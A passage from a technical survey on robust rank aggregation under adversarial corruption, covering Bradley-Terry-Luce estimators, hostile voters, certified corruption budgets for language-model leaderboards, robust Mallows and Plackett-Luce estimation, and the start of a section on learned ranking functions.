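For example, a film of weight 2 beats a film of weight 1 two thirds of the time. Only the ratios between weights matter, and an item's score usually means the logarithm of its weight. Language-model leaderboards use the same statistical model, as *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes. A voter, usually a person, sees two language models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

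The comparison graph has a point for each of the m items and an edge for each compared pair. If no chain of edges links two items, the data contain no information about which is better. Many theorems assume a random graph that includes each pair independently with probability p. Such a graph is very likely to be connected once the average item has somewhat more than log m opponents, where log m is about 7 for 1,000 items.

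The two standard estimators are maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable. Rank Centrality uses a random walk over the items. At each step, the walk selects each opponent of the current item with the same small probability, and moves to a selected opponent with probability equal to the share of their comparisons that the opponent won. If these shares equal the true probabilities, the walk spends time at each item in proportion to its weight. On clean data, the errors of both estimators go to zero as the number of comparisons grows.

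### Comparisons, pairs or voters

An adversary's power at 5% corruption depends on what the 5% refers to. Suppose many people compare every pair among 50 films, and an adversary wants to promote one of them. The other 49 films all have weight 1.

If the adversary can alter any 5% of the votes in each pair, some error remains however much data is collected. A film of weight 1 wins half its comparisons, which the adversary can raise to 55%. A film of weight 1.5 wins 60%, which the adversary can lower to 55%, making the two weights indistinguishable. If the limit is instead 5% of all votes, the adversary can rewrite every vote involving the film, because it appears in only 49 of the 1,225 pairs, which hold 4% of the votes.

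If the adversary controls every vote on some pairs and none on the others, the error can go to zero. With enough votes, each clean pair gives the exact ratio of its two items' weights, so the learner only has to work out which pairs are clean.

The error can also vanish if the adversary controls 5% of the voters and each voter answers many questions. An honest voter who compares a film of weight 1 with the other 49 picks it about 25 times, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a hostile voter who picks it all 49 times is easy to spot.

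A bound for one of these units can be useless for another. If 1% of voters are hostile and 100 random voters judge each pair, about 63% of the pairs contain at least one hostile vote. A guarantee that allows only a few corrupted pairs then doesn't apply.

With a less flexible adversary, the error can shrink to zero as votes accumulate, even when individual votes are corrupted. In *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016) assumed that a share η of votes comes from people who answer in reverse, so that an item with a 2/3 chance of winning a comparison among honest voters has a 1/3 chance among hostile ones. If P is the honest probability, the item's overall share of wins is η + (1 − 2η)P. A learner who knows η can solve this for P. Dividing by 1 − 2η magnifies the random error, so the number of votes needed grows like 1/(1 − 2η)², which at η = 0.4 is 25 times as many as with no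 hostile voters. Suh and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate. But their hostile voters never coordinate or pick targets, so the result has little bearing on deliberate attacks.

### When the adversary corrupts whole pairs

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) studies an adversary that knows the true weights, sees all the data, and can add, delete or change pairs. It first assumes an unlimited number of votes per pair, so that the exact win probability of every clean pair is known.

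Their example has five items and seven compared pairs. The adversary changes only the three pairs that link items 1 and 2 to the other items (1–3, 1–4 and 2–4). It raises item 1's chance of beating each of items 3 and 4 from 1/3 to 7/11, and item 2's chance of beating item 4 from 1/2 to 7/9.

| Item | True weight | Weight that fits the corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/70 | 14/70 |
| 2 | 14/70 | 28/70 |
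| 3 | 14/70 | 8/70 |
| 4 | 14/70 | 8/70 |
| 5 | 21/70 | 12/70 |

All seven pairs fit the false weights exactly, so the data contain no sign of tampering. The weakest item now ranks second and the strongest ranks third. The adversary doubled the weights of items 1 and 2 and multiplied the others by 4/7, so the weight ratios within each group are unchanged.

A cut is a division of the items into two groups. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the learner can identify the true weights if and only if every cut has more clean edges than corrupted ones crossing it. If the adversary corrupts at least half the edges across some cut, it can make those edges fit rescaled weights, as in the example. The false weights then fit at least as many of the edges across that cut as the true weights do.

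The converse also has a short proof. Given any wrong set of weights, we can divide each item's wrong weight by its true weight, then put the items with the largest ratio in one group and the rest in another. The wrong weights give the wrong probability for every clean edge between the groups. Most of these edges are clean, so the wrong weights fit only a minority of the edges on that cut, whereas the true weights fit a majority on every cut.

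In the five-item example, corrupting two of the three linking pairs would violate the condition. Agarwal and colleagues found that two real data sets from earlier work, one about GIFs and one about YouTube videos, had cuts where corrupting a single pair was enough to violate it.

Random graphs have no such weak points. Suppose the adversary can corrupt at most a share η of each item's pairs. If we split the items into equal halves, about half of each item's pairs are with items in the other half. An adversary with η = 1/4 can corrupt half of those pairs if it corrupts no others. Unequal splits are harder to attack, because each item in the smaller group has more than half of its pairs with items in the larger group. The threshold is therefore 1/4, provided the average item has at least a large constant times log m opponents.

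The limit on corrupted comparisons has to apply to each item separately. If it applied only to the total, the adversary could concentrate the corruption on one item. With 100 items and all 4,950 pairs compared, corrupting 50 of one item's 99 pairs, about 1% of the total, is enough to make its weight unidentifiable.

Checking every cut would take far too long, so the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues looks for inconsistent cycles. Under the BTL model, the odds that one item beats another equal the ratio of their weights, so the odds around any closed loop multiply to 1. In the example, the true odds are 1/2 for item 1 against item 3, 1 for item 3 against item 4, and 2 for item 4 against item 1. If the adversary changes only the pair 1–3, its odds become 7/4 and the product becomes 3.5. At least one of the three pairs must then be corrupt, although the product does not show which. The algorithm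 works as follows:

1. Find the short cycles whose product differs from 1 by more than sampling error can explain.
2. Give each pair a suspicion level between 0 and 1. The levels in each inconsistent cycle must add up to at least 1, and the levels at each item must stay within a permitted share of its pairs. A linear program finds the levels with the smallest total.
3. Delete the pairs whose level is above a threshold, and estimate the weights from the rest with a random-walk method similar to Rank Centrality.

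This works on random graphs because a short chain of clean pairs connects the two items of any badly corrupted pair, and the chain and the corrupted pair together form an inconsistent cycle. With L votes per pair and weights in a bounded range, the error is of order √(log m / L), the same as without an adversary, so it goes to zero as L grows.

The proof allows the adversary a much smaller share than 1/4. It requires

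η ≤ log(mp) / (125 log m),

where mp is the average number of opponents. This is never more than 0.8%, and on sparse graphs it goes to zero as m grows. With 10,000 items, each item needs about 215 opponents before the theorem allows even one corrupted pair per item. In simulations the method withstood much higher rates, while two standard methods got steadily worse as η rose.

### When the adversary controls voters

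*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) assumes that a share η of the voters is hostile. In distributed computing, "Byzantine" participants are those who may behave in any way. The hostile voters know the true weights, the honest votes and the algorithm, and they can coordinate. The learner decides in advance who compares which items, without knowing who is hostile.

Rank Centrality fails even if the hostile voters pick the weaker item every time. If honest voters prefer an item to its rival with probability 2/3 and 20% of voters are hostile, the item wins 53% of the votes, and its apparent odds fall from 2 to 1.14. Adding voters in the same proportions does not help. Datar and colleagues proved that for some weights the relative error stays above a constant multiple of η. The constant is only about 0.004 when the largest weight is twice the smallest, but the damage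 in simulations was much greater. With 200 items and about 30% hostile voters, the ranking was almost unrelated to the true one.

Their own method removes suspicious voters before running Rank Centrality. It takes one item at a time and asks the same L voters to compare it with each of its g opponents. Honest voters' totals differ from the expected total by only about √g. A hostile voter could still produce an ordinary total by favouring the item against half its opponents and opposing it against the other half, so the method computes each voter's signed total for every way of assigning a plus or minus sign to the opponents. If too many voters are far from the median under some assignment, it discards those voters' answers about that item. The median is reliable because most voters are honest.

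A hostile voter can avoid removal by keeping every signed total within a few multiples of √g of the median. But then the voter can shift the average answer by only about 1/√g per question. For any η below one half by a fixed margin, Datar and colleagues proved that the relative error is at most a constant times

max( g/L, √(log L / g) ).

The constant depends on the range of the weights, and L must be at least a multiple of g. Extra voters reduce only the first term, so the error vanishes only if each voter also answers more questions about each item. Similarly, in learning from untrusted batches, each voter corresponds to a batch, and larger batches lower the error floor.

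The method is slow because there are 2^g sign assignments. A faster version splits the opponents into groups of about log₂ m and tests each group separately. It takes time of order m², but the second term of its error bound falls only like √(log log m / log m). Because the bound also has a factor of 480, it is about 209 for a million items with equal weights and unlimited voters, which is vacuous for a relative error. Datar and colleagues point out that, with the thresholds from the proof, the filter would remove nobody until there were more than 10²¹ items. They loosened the thresholds for their experiments, where the faster version had about half the error of Rank Centrality.

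As with other contaminated data, no method can handle η ≥ 1/2, because the learner cannot tell which half of the voters is honest.

The guarantee requires knowing which answers came from the same voter. An attacker who spreads votes over thousands of accounts, using each once, is in effect corrupting individual votes, and the error then has a positive lower bound.

### When the adversary only adds honest comparisons

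A milder adversary chooses which extra pairs people compare but cannot influence their answers. Such uneven data are common. Chess players, for example, mostly play opponents from their own country. Even correctly labelled additions can make some of the best classifiers perform badly.

Extra comparisons within a group of items can keep Rank Centrality's random walk in that group for longer, so it takes more time to balance the group against the rest. *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (Lee, Makur and Singh, 2026) gives an example in which adding one edge to a graph reduces the spectral gap, a measure of how quickly the walk spreads. The paper also shows that Rank Centrality keeps its usual error rate if the gap stays above a constant.

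Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary*, found a way to undo the adversary's additions. They begin with a random graph to which the adversary adds edges, then give each edge a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weighted graph behaves like a random one. A suitable weighting must exist, since a weight of 1 on the original edges and 0 on the added ones would do. The algorithm finds one that is about as good, without knowing which edges are original, in time nearly proportional to the size of the graph. Maximum likelihood with these weights then finds the top K items from order

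m log m / Δ²

original comparisons, where Δ is the gap in score between the K-th item and the next. No method needs fewer, up to a constant factor. When Δ is larger than about 1/log m, the guarantee needs up to log² m times the minimum.

In October 2026, Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, proved that the weights are unnecessary. For weights in a bounded range, plain maximum likelihood and plain Rank Centrality both estimate every score to within order

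(log m)^(3/2) / √λ.

Here λ is the algebraic connectivity of the comparison graph. It is the minimum, over all lists v of m numbers that sum to zero and whose squares sum to 1, of the sum of L_ij(v_i − v_j)² over pairs of items, where L_ij is the number of comparisons between items i and j. An extra comparison adds a nonnegative term to this sum, so λ cannot fall. The spectral gap can fall because its definition also divides by the number of comparisons each item has.

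Yang and Ma illustrated the role of λ with human votes on 30 language models. They compared two designs, each with 1,650 comparisons in total and 110 per model. One mostly repeated comparisons within groups of three models and had a λ of about 8. The other spread the comparisons over all the models and had a λ of about 95, which makes the error bound 3.5 times smaller. The second design also gave more accurate scores.

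The theorem holds even if the adversary knows the true scores and sees the first round of results before choosing the extra comparisons. It could, for example, request more comparisons for items that were lucky in the first round. The proof first bounds the noise in the first-round results without reference to the adversary's choices, then bounds the noise in the extra results given those choices. The theorem does not apply if the adversary also determines some of the results.

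### Recovering the whole preference matrix

Corrupted pairs can also be treated as errors in a matrix. If s_i is the score of item i, the log-odds that item i beats item j are s_i − s_j. The matrix of these log-odds has rank 2, meaning that every row is a combination of the same two rows. Corruption changes some entries and breaks this pattern. Robust principal component analysis splits the corrupted matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part that contains the errors. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) applies this method to preference data for language models.

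When people have compared every pair often enough, the theorem allows up to m/(1024μ²) corrupted pairs per item, where m is the number of items and μ measures how far a few items dominate the table. For evenly spread scores, the definition gives a μ² of about 2. The adversary may then corrupt about 0.05% of each item's pairs, so it can corrupt one pair per item only if there are at least 2,048 items. The paper's formula for μ has an extra factor of √(m/2), apparently a misprint, which would rule out any corruption. The cycle method guarantees a higher tolerance of 0.8% when every pair has been compared.

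If some pairs are missing, the theorem also requires each corruption to be tiny, of order (log m)/m times the smallest gap between two scores, so it does not cover an adversary who reverses results. The method did well in simulations with 500 items and about 20% of entries corrupted, but the corruptions had random positions and signs, so the simulations did not test a coordinated attack on a cut.

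### Certificates for leaderboard claims

A leaderboard's operator does not know what share of the votes is corrupt. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) calculates how many corrupted votes a claim can withstand. The operator can then publish statements such as "model A is better than model B, unless more than 1,546 of their votes are corrupted".

In the calculation, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on A in every vote between A and B. The bet size λ is here a number between 0 and 2. A win for A multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ/2, a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ/2, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If A is no better than B, honest votes do not increase the wealth on average, so the probability that they ever bring it to 20 is at most 5%. A forged vote can multiply the wealth by at most 1 + λ/2. The certified number is therefore how many times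 one can divide the wealth by 1 + λ/2 before it falls below 20.

Suppose A wins 6,000 of 10,000 votes and λ = 0.2. The logarithm of the wealth is

6,000 · ln 1.1 + 4,000 · ln 0.9 ≈ 150.4.

Subtracting ln 20 leaves 147.4, and dividing by ln 1.1 gives 1,546 forged votes. If an attacker can alter votes after seeing them, each altered vote does about twice as much damage, because turning a loss into a win changes a factor of 0.9 into 1.1. The claim still holds with up to 734 altered votes.

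These numbers are close to the best possible. If A and B are equally good, an attacker can produce the same result by adding 2,000 forged wins to 8,000 honest votes, or by reversing 1,000 losses among 10,000 honest votes. Khosravi and Huo proved that no valid certificate can reliably exceed these limits by much. Smaller bets get closer to these limits but need more data to start, so the method runs 14 bet sizes in parallel.

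The guarantee holds simultaneously at all times, even if the attacker watches the published number and casts all its votes in one burst. The certificate shows only that A had an advantage over B at some point. If the win probability is stable, this means A is better. A variant of the method covers the average advantage when the probability changes.

Khosravi and Huo followed four pairs of models in 1.8 million votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. The order of the clearly separated pairs withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, and the order of the closest pair withstood about 200. When they certified all pairs together, the method could not separate GPT-4o from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also replayed the votes with a burst of 400 forged ones added to promote a slightly worse model. Standard confidence intervals then certified the false order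 every time, while the new certificates did so about 1% of the time.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) searches for a small set of votes whose removal changes the top of the ranking, then refits the BTL model without them to confirm the change. Finding such a set proves that the ranking is fragile, but failing to find one does not prove that it is robust, because the search is approximate and may miss a damaging set.

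### Where the bounds do not match

The table uses g for the number of opponents per item and L for the number of votes per pair. It omits constants except in the limits on η.

| What the adversary controls | Limit for any method | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A share η of each item's pairs, sparse random graph | η below 1/4 | η up to log(mp)/(125 log m), with a fast method |
| A share η of votes, always in reverse, with η unknown | m log m / ((1 − 2η)²Δ²) votes | m log² m / ((1 − 2η)⁴Δ⁴) votes |
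| A share η of voters | η below 1/2 | any η below 1/2, with error max(g/L, √(log L / g)) |
| Which extra pairs honest voters compare | error √(log m / (mpL)) | error (log m)^(3/2) / √(mpL), without reweighting |

The true weights are identifiable up to a corrupted share of 1/4, so the gap for corrupted pairs is computational. On denser graphs, where the number of opponents per item grows like a power of m, Datar and colleagues report that Agarwal and colleagues also have a slower algorithm that tolerates 1/4. For sparse graphs, no fast method that tolerates a constant share of corrupted pairs seems to have appeared since 2020.

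For reversed votes, Δ is the gap in weight between the K-th item and the next, divided by the largest weight. At η = 0.4 and Δ = 0.1, the guarantee for unknown η requires 2,500 · log m times as many votes as the lower bound. Suh and colleagues show that their two-step approach, which estimates η first, cannot avoid requiring extra votes, but a different approach might.

The share of hostile voters that the method tolerates is optimal, but nobody has shown that its error is optimal too. The error bound does not improve as η falls, whereas the argument for untrusted batches suggests that the error must be at least of order η/√g when each voter answers g questions about one item. The method also needs at least order log m votes per pair, while Rank Centrality needs only a constant number on clean data. Datar and colleagues leave open whether fewer votes would be enough.

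The question about added comparisons is nearly settled. Yang and colleagues asked in 2024 whether reweighting was necessary. The 2026 theorem shows that it is not, but its error bound has an extra factor of log m. It is unclear whether that factor reflects a weakness of the plain estimators or only of the proof. The proof takes about log m steps and shows that the number of items with large errors shrinks by a factor of four at each step.

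## Can a central ranking be recovered when some voters submit false rankings?

In some surveys and elections, each voter ranks all the items. A film club, for example, might ask every member to rank the same films, then look for one central ranking around which the honest ballots vary. The adversary now controls whole rankings, so η is the share of false ballots.

### The Kemeny consensus and the Mallows model

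Kendall's tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they order differently. The rankings ABC and BAC are at distance 1 because they disagree only about A and B, while ABC and CBA are at distance 3 because they disagree about all three pairs. The Kemeny consensus is the ranking with the smallest total distance to the rankings that voters submit.

The Mallows model assumes a true central ranking. A ballot at distance k from it has probability proportional to φ^k, where φ is between 0 and 1. At φ = 0 every honest voter submits the central ranking, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely. If the central ranking is ABC and φ = 1/2, the probabilities are as follows.

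| Ballot | Distance from ABC | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 38.1% |
| BAC, ACB | 1 | 19.0% each |
| BCA, CAB | 2 | 9.5% each |
| CBA | 3 | 4.8% |

A comes before B on two thirds of these ballots and before C on 76%. In general, two items that are adjacent in the central ranking appear in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ), and items further apart are in the right order more often. In a long ranking, a typical item is about 1/(1 − φ) places from its central position, or 50 places when φ = 0.98.

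The likelihood of a set of ballots depends on the central ranking only through its total distance from them, so maximum likelihood selects the Kemeny consensus. Liu and Moitra (2021) warn in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* that a single outlying sample can usually ruin a maximum likelihood estimate. One false ballot does less harm here because replacing a ballot changes the margin on each pair by at most two votes. The Kemeny consensus is vulnerable mainly because a small coalition can attack many close pairs at once.

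Suppose there are 1,000 items and φ = 0.98, so honest voters order neighbours correctly only 50.5% of the time. A Huber adversary controls 1.1% of the ballots and submits the same ranking on each, which is the central ranking with the first and second items swapped, the third and fourth swapped, and so on. With enough voters, the wrong order has a majority on all 500 swapped pairs. The false ballots agree with the honest majority on every other pair, so the Kemeny consensus is exactly the adversary's ranking.

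### How much the adversary can hide

The error floor depends on how similar two Mallows models with different central rankings can be. Liu and Moitra measure this with position vectors, which list the place of each item. The position vector of ABC is (1, 2, 3) and that of BAC is (2, 1, 3), so the Euclidean distance between them is √2. They proved that the total variation distance between two Mallows models with the same φ is, up to constant factors,

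(1 − φ) · (Euclidean distance between the central position vectors),

as long as this product is at most 1/2. An adversary can therefore hide a Euclidean distance of order η/(1 − φ).

Kendall's distance would not work in this formula because it counts all disputed pairs equally, and some pairs provide more evidence than others. If two items are d places apart in the central ranking, the share of ballots that order them correctly exceeds one half by an amount of order d(1 − φ), until this excess levels off. A disputed pair therefore provides evidence in proportion to d. Liu and Moitra show that the sum of d over all disputed pairs equals half the squared Euclidean distance. For example, moving one item ten places and swapping ten separate pairs of neighbours both change the order of ten pairs, but the Euclidean distance is 10.5 for the move and 4.5 for the swaps, so the swaps are easier to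 hide.

Liu and Moitra's main result is an efficient estimator that nearly reaches this floor under nasty noise. For η < 0.1, its Euclidean error is at most a constant times

η log(1/η) / (1 − φ),

however many items there are. In the example with 1,000 items, this is 2.5, ignoring the constant, while the error of the Kemeny consensus is √1,000, or 32.

The Kemeny consensus does badly because it uses only the share of voters who prefer one item to the other in each pair. A full ballot contains more information. In the example, an honest ballot has about 252 of the 500 swapped pairs in the right order, with a standard deviation of 11, and a false ballot has none. Liu and Moitra proved that if the learner sees each voter's order for only a fixed number of items, no method can guarantee a total variation error below order η√m.

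When honest voters agree more closely, taking the majority vote on each pair of items is enough to recover the central ranking. A nasty adversary can change the share of voters who prefer one item to another by at most η, so with enough voters every majority stays correct if η is below 1/(1 + φ) − 1/2. At φ = 1/2, this threshold is 16.7%.

The estimator needs about (m/η)² ballots, up to logarithmic factors. That is 160,000 for 20 items at η = 0.05, and more than 8 billion for the 1,000 items above. On clean data, averaging the position vectors gives an error of order √(m/n)/(1 − φ), which falls to η/(1 − φ) at about m/η² ballots. The theorem therefore requires about m times as many ballots as it takes to bring sampling error alone down to that level.

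### Estimating the ranking and the covariance in turn

Liu and Moitra estimate the mean of the position vectors, then sort the items by their estimated positions. Filtering can estimate this mean accurately only if the learner knows the covariance of the honest data. The positions in a ranking depend on each other, since an item can move up only if others move down.

These dependencies are simple if one builds a ballot by inserting the items in the order of the central ranking. Each new item starts at the bottom and overtakes k of the items already there with probability proportional to φ^k, independently of the earlier insertions. An item's place on the ballot is then

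its central place − (earlier items it overtakes) + (later items that overtake it).

Each of the two counts is independent from item to item, with variance close to φ/(1 − φ)², so the covariance of each list of counts is known. But computing the counts requires the central ranking, which the learner is trying to find.

The algorithm gets round this by improving both estimates in turn:

1. Guess φ from a fine grid of values. A test at the end rejects the wrong guesses.
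2. Add dummy items at both ends of every ballot, so that the real items near the ends have the same variance as those in the middle.
3. Estimate the mean position vector with a filter that needs only an upper bound on the variance, and sort. The error is of order √η/(1 − φ).
4. Compute the two lists of counts as if this rough ranking were the central one. Their covariance is then close to the known one, and the gap is proportional to the error in the rough ranking.
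5. Estimate the means of the counts with a filter that uses the known covariance, combine them into new positions and sort again.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 about 10 log(1/η) times.

Let e be the error multiplied by 1 − φ. Each round replaces e with at most a constant times √(ηe) + η log(1/η). At η = 0.0001, ignoring the constant, e falls from 0.01 to 0.0019 in the first round and levels off at 0.0013. The factor log(1/η) is larger than the √log(1/η) for normal data because the counts have exponential tails, which are heavier than normal tails.

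The constants in the proof are far from practical. For 1,000 items, φ = 0.98 and η = 0.011, step 2 adds about 570,000 dummy items at each end of every ballot.

### What a coalition can achieve

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concerns voting rules that choose a winner from at least three candidates. If every candidate can win and the rule is not a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins, then some voter can gain by lying in some situation.

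Liu and Moitra's result limits the effect of the lies. Suppose c of n voters collude, where c is at most n/10, and the others vote honestly according to a Mallows model. The error is then at most of order

( (c/n) · log(n/c) + m/√n ) / (1 − φ),

ignoring logarithms in the second term. With a million voters, 100 items, φ = 0.98 and a coalition of 50,000, the two terms contribute about 7.5 and 5, ignoring constants. According to Liu and Moitra, earlier work by Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz made weaker assumptions about honest voters but covered only coalitions of up to about √n, or 1,000 in this example, and a fixed number of candidates.

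This does not contradict the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns voting rules that prevent any gain from lying, however small, and makes no assumption about how honest preferences arise. Under the new bound, a coalition could still decide the winner while the overall error stays small, because swapping the top two candidates changes the ranking by a Euclidean distance of only 1.4.

### Breakdown functions

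Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, measure robustness without assuming a Mallows model. They use a breakdown function, which gives the smallest change in the distribution of ballots, in total variation distance, that moves the consensus by at least a given amount. The usual breakdown point is uninformative for rankings because no ranking is infinitely far from another.

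The function depends heavily on the electorate. If nearly all the ballots are identical, an adversary has to change about half of them to alter the Kemeny consensus. If the ballots are spread almost evenly over all possible rankings, far fewer changes are enough. Suppose 1,000 voters rank some films, and in every pair the film ranked higher in the consensus wins by 505 votes to 495. If six voters whose ballots match the consensus reverse their rankings, every pair goes 501 to 499 the other way, and the whole consensus is reversed. In a less extreme example with four items, Goibert and colleagues found that changing less than 5% of the distribution was enough to flip at least half of the six pairs.

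The consensus ranking depends on how the distance between rankings is measured. Using the sum of squared differences in position gives the Borda count, which orders items by their average position. In the following examples, voters rank ten films, and each false ballot puts B first and A last. The last two columns show the share of false ballots needed to move B above A.

| Honest ballots | Kemeny | Borda |
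|---|---|---|
| A and B take the top two places, with A ahead on 60% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| A first and B last on 51%; B first and A second on 49% | 2.0% | 31% |

Each false ballot puts B nine places ahead of A. In the first case, honest ballots put A ahead by only 0.2 places on average, so a small share of false ballots is enough to reverse the Borda order. In the second case, the honest gap is wide on average, but A's majority over B is slim. Goibert and colleagues likewise concluded that no distance gives the most robust consensus for every size of change. They illustrate this with a plot for one distribution over four items, but they don't prove it, and the plot shows only lower bounds for two of the three distances.

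Allowing ties makes the consensus harder for false rankings to change. Goibert and colleagues start from the Kemeny consensus and merge items into tied groups when the vote between them is within a chosen threshold of an even split. When the ballots were split between two rankings that differ in one pair of neighbours, a threshold of five percentage points made the result almost as robust as possible, with little loss of accuracy. If the threshold is 50 points, all the items are tied, so no attack can change the result, but it is useless as a ranking.

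Part of this improvement comes from the measure of damage, which counts turning a tie into a strict order as no damage. A distributor who wants a film to rank above its close rivals would still benefit from breaking a tie. The experiments also used only four items, because an attack can change the probability of every possible ranking, and ten items already have 3.6 million possible rankings.

### Voting rules compared in 2026

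van Elst, Le Caillec and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation*, tested several rules on 100 ballots over eight items, with φ = 0.5 and 30 false ballots. One rule was Copeland's, which ranks items by their pairwise wins minus their losses. Another was the footrule method, which orders items by their median position. The table gives the average number of wrongly ordered pairs, out of 28, over 100 trials.

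| Rule | Uniformly random false ballots | False ballots based on the reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Copeland | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Footrule | 1.04 | 1.26 |

The latest version of the paper describes the false ballots in the last column as exact reversals of the central ranking, but the numbers do not fit that description. Honest voters order neighbours correctly two thirds of the time, so 30% exact reversals would leave the right order with only 47% support, and the Kemeny consensus would get about four pairs wrong. An earlier version describes ballots that vary around the reversed ranking. If they vary as much as the honest ones, the right order keeps 57% support, which is consistent with an error of 0.58. The experiment therefore does not show how the rules perform against the worst attack.

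The Kemeny consensus is NP-hard to compute in general, but van Elst and colleagues found a substitute that needs little computation. It starts from the Borda or Copeland ranking and swaps adjacent items whenever a majority of voters prefers the opposite order, until no such pair remains. In their tests, the resulting ranking's total distance to the ballots was almost exactly as small as that of the Kemeny consensus.

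Copeland was not always more robust than Borda. In another experiment, voters in a network exchanged scores with their neighbours, and van Elst and colleagues measured the share of corrupt voters needed to change the order of at least one pair of items. For 15 items and 250 voters, this share was about 5% for Copeland and 1% for Borda. With 500 voters, it was 8% for Copeland and 16% for Borda.

### Plackett-Luce and mixtures

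Liu and Moitra called efficient robust learning of other ranking models an important open problem. The best-known alternative is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the BTL model from pairs to full rankings. Each item has a weight. The voter picks the top item with probability proportional to its weight, then fills each later position in the same way from the remaining items.

For clean data, *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) proved finite-sample bounds for maximum likelihood under the Plackett-Luce model, and its bound on the expected error matches a known lower bound. The BTL results for hostile voters do not settle the contaminated case, because they assume that each voter's answers are independent. In a Plackett-Luce ranking of 50 equally good films, an honest voter puts any given film above all 49 others 2% of the time, so such a ballot is not suspicious, but it would be extremely unlikely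 if the 49 comparisons were independent.

Longer ballots cannot remove the error either. One can generate a Plackett-Luce ranking by giving each item an independent exponential arrival time whose rate is the item's weight, then ranking the items in order of arrival. Raising one weight by a small fraction x changes the distribution of that item's arrival time by about 0.37x in total variation distance. It changes the distribution of rankings by at most the same amount. A Huber adversary with η = 0.05 can therefore hide a 14% difference in an item's weight, however many items each voter ranks.

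Two proposals for making Plackett-Luce methods more robust give no guarantee of recovering the true weights from data that an adversary has contaminated:

- Pan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation against Model Misspecification*, raise the likelihood of every ranking to the same power, α/(α + n), where α is a setting. With α = 100, 10,000 rankings count as about 99. This gives more influence to the prior, the learner's initial assumption about the weights, but it does not reduce the influence of false rankings relative to honest ones. With a flat prior, the estimate would be the same as for ordinary maximum likelihood.
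- *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) trains against the worst change in the ranking labels within a chosen total variation distance. It shows how to find that worst case quickly by sorting the scores. Its theorems concern how well the algorithm minimises this worst-case loss.

Mixture models describe electorates with several groups, each with its own central ranking or weights. Liu and Moitra's *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (2018) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for mixtures of any constant number of Mallows models, but it assumes clean data. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) starts with the more basic question of whether the rankings determine the groups' weights at all. Treating the false ballots as one more group would not make these methods robust, because an adversary's ballots need not follow either model.

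A single Mallows model can thus be learned efficiently from contaminated full rankings, with error within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, when η is below 0.1 and there are enough ballots. There seems to be no later result with a comparable guarantee for a single Plackett-Luce model or for mixtures of either model, though the literature searches were limited and may have missed one.

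## What is guaranteed for a ranking function learned from labelled examples or clicks?

A ranking of existing films does not include films released later. To rank new items, a learner needs a scorer, which is a function that computes a score from an item's features, such as a film's genre and length. The learner fits the scorer to labelled examples and then sorts new items by their scores.

Ranking with only two labels, positive and negative, is called bipartite ranking. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that the scorer puts a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect scorer has an AUC of 1 and a random scorer 0.5. For graded labels such as ratings, the corresponding measure is the pairwise risk, the probability that the scorer puts two random examples in the wrong order.

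### One bad example, many bad pairs

A learner can estimate the pairwise risk by averaging over all pairs in the sample. Each example belongs to n − 1 pairs, so if the adversary controls a share η of the examples, the share of pairs that contain at least one of them is

1 − (1 − η)² = 2η − η².

This is 19% at η = 0.1 and reaches one half at η ≈ 0.29.

The pairs also depend on each other, because many of them share an example, but the uniform deviation Δ is still about as large as for n/2 independent pairs. This is because one can split the sample into n/2 separate pairs, which are independent, and averaging over all pairs is the same as averaging the results of all such splits.

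The basic bound for ERM also holds for ranking, with η replaced by 2η − η², so ERM's excess pairwise risk is at most 4η − 2η² + 2Δ. At η = 0.1, this bound is 0.38 even with unlimited data, which is not much better than random scores.

For the AUC, the adversary can do more damage if one label is rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples are positive, and the adversary replaces 100 of them with false examples also labelled positive. This corrupts only 1% of the sample but 20% of the positive-negative pairs.

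In other cases ranking is easier than classification. Suppose an adversary with η = 0.1 has hidden whether people like a popular film that accounts for 20% of reviews, and the site knows the right label for every other film. A classifier may be wrong on that 20%. A scorer can put the film below all the liked films and above all the disliked ones, which is correct whether or not people like it.

This no longer works with finer labels. Suppose the popular film's true ratings are either all 9 or all 1 out of 10, while the other films have ratings between 3 and 7. The adversary changes half of the popular film's ratings to the other value, so the site cannot tell which case is true. Pairs that compare a review of this film with a review of another make up 32% of all pairs. Wherever the site ranks the film, it gets at least half of these pairs wrong in one of the two cases. The unavoidable risk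 is therefore at least 0.16, or 2η(1 − 2η) in general. The ERM bound is about twice as large for small η. The best constant lies between the two and seems to be unknown.

### Medians over blocks of pairs

Practical learners replace the count of misordered pairs with a convex loss, which can be arbitrarily large on a single pair. Laforgue and colleagues extended median-of-means to this problem. Their method averages the loss over all pairs within each block, so a false example still affects only one block. However, it ignores every pair whose members are in different blocks.

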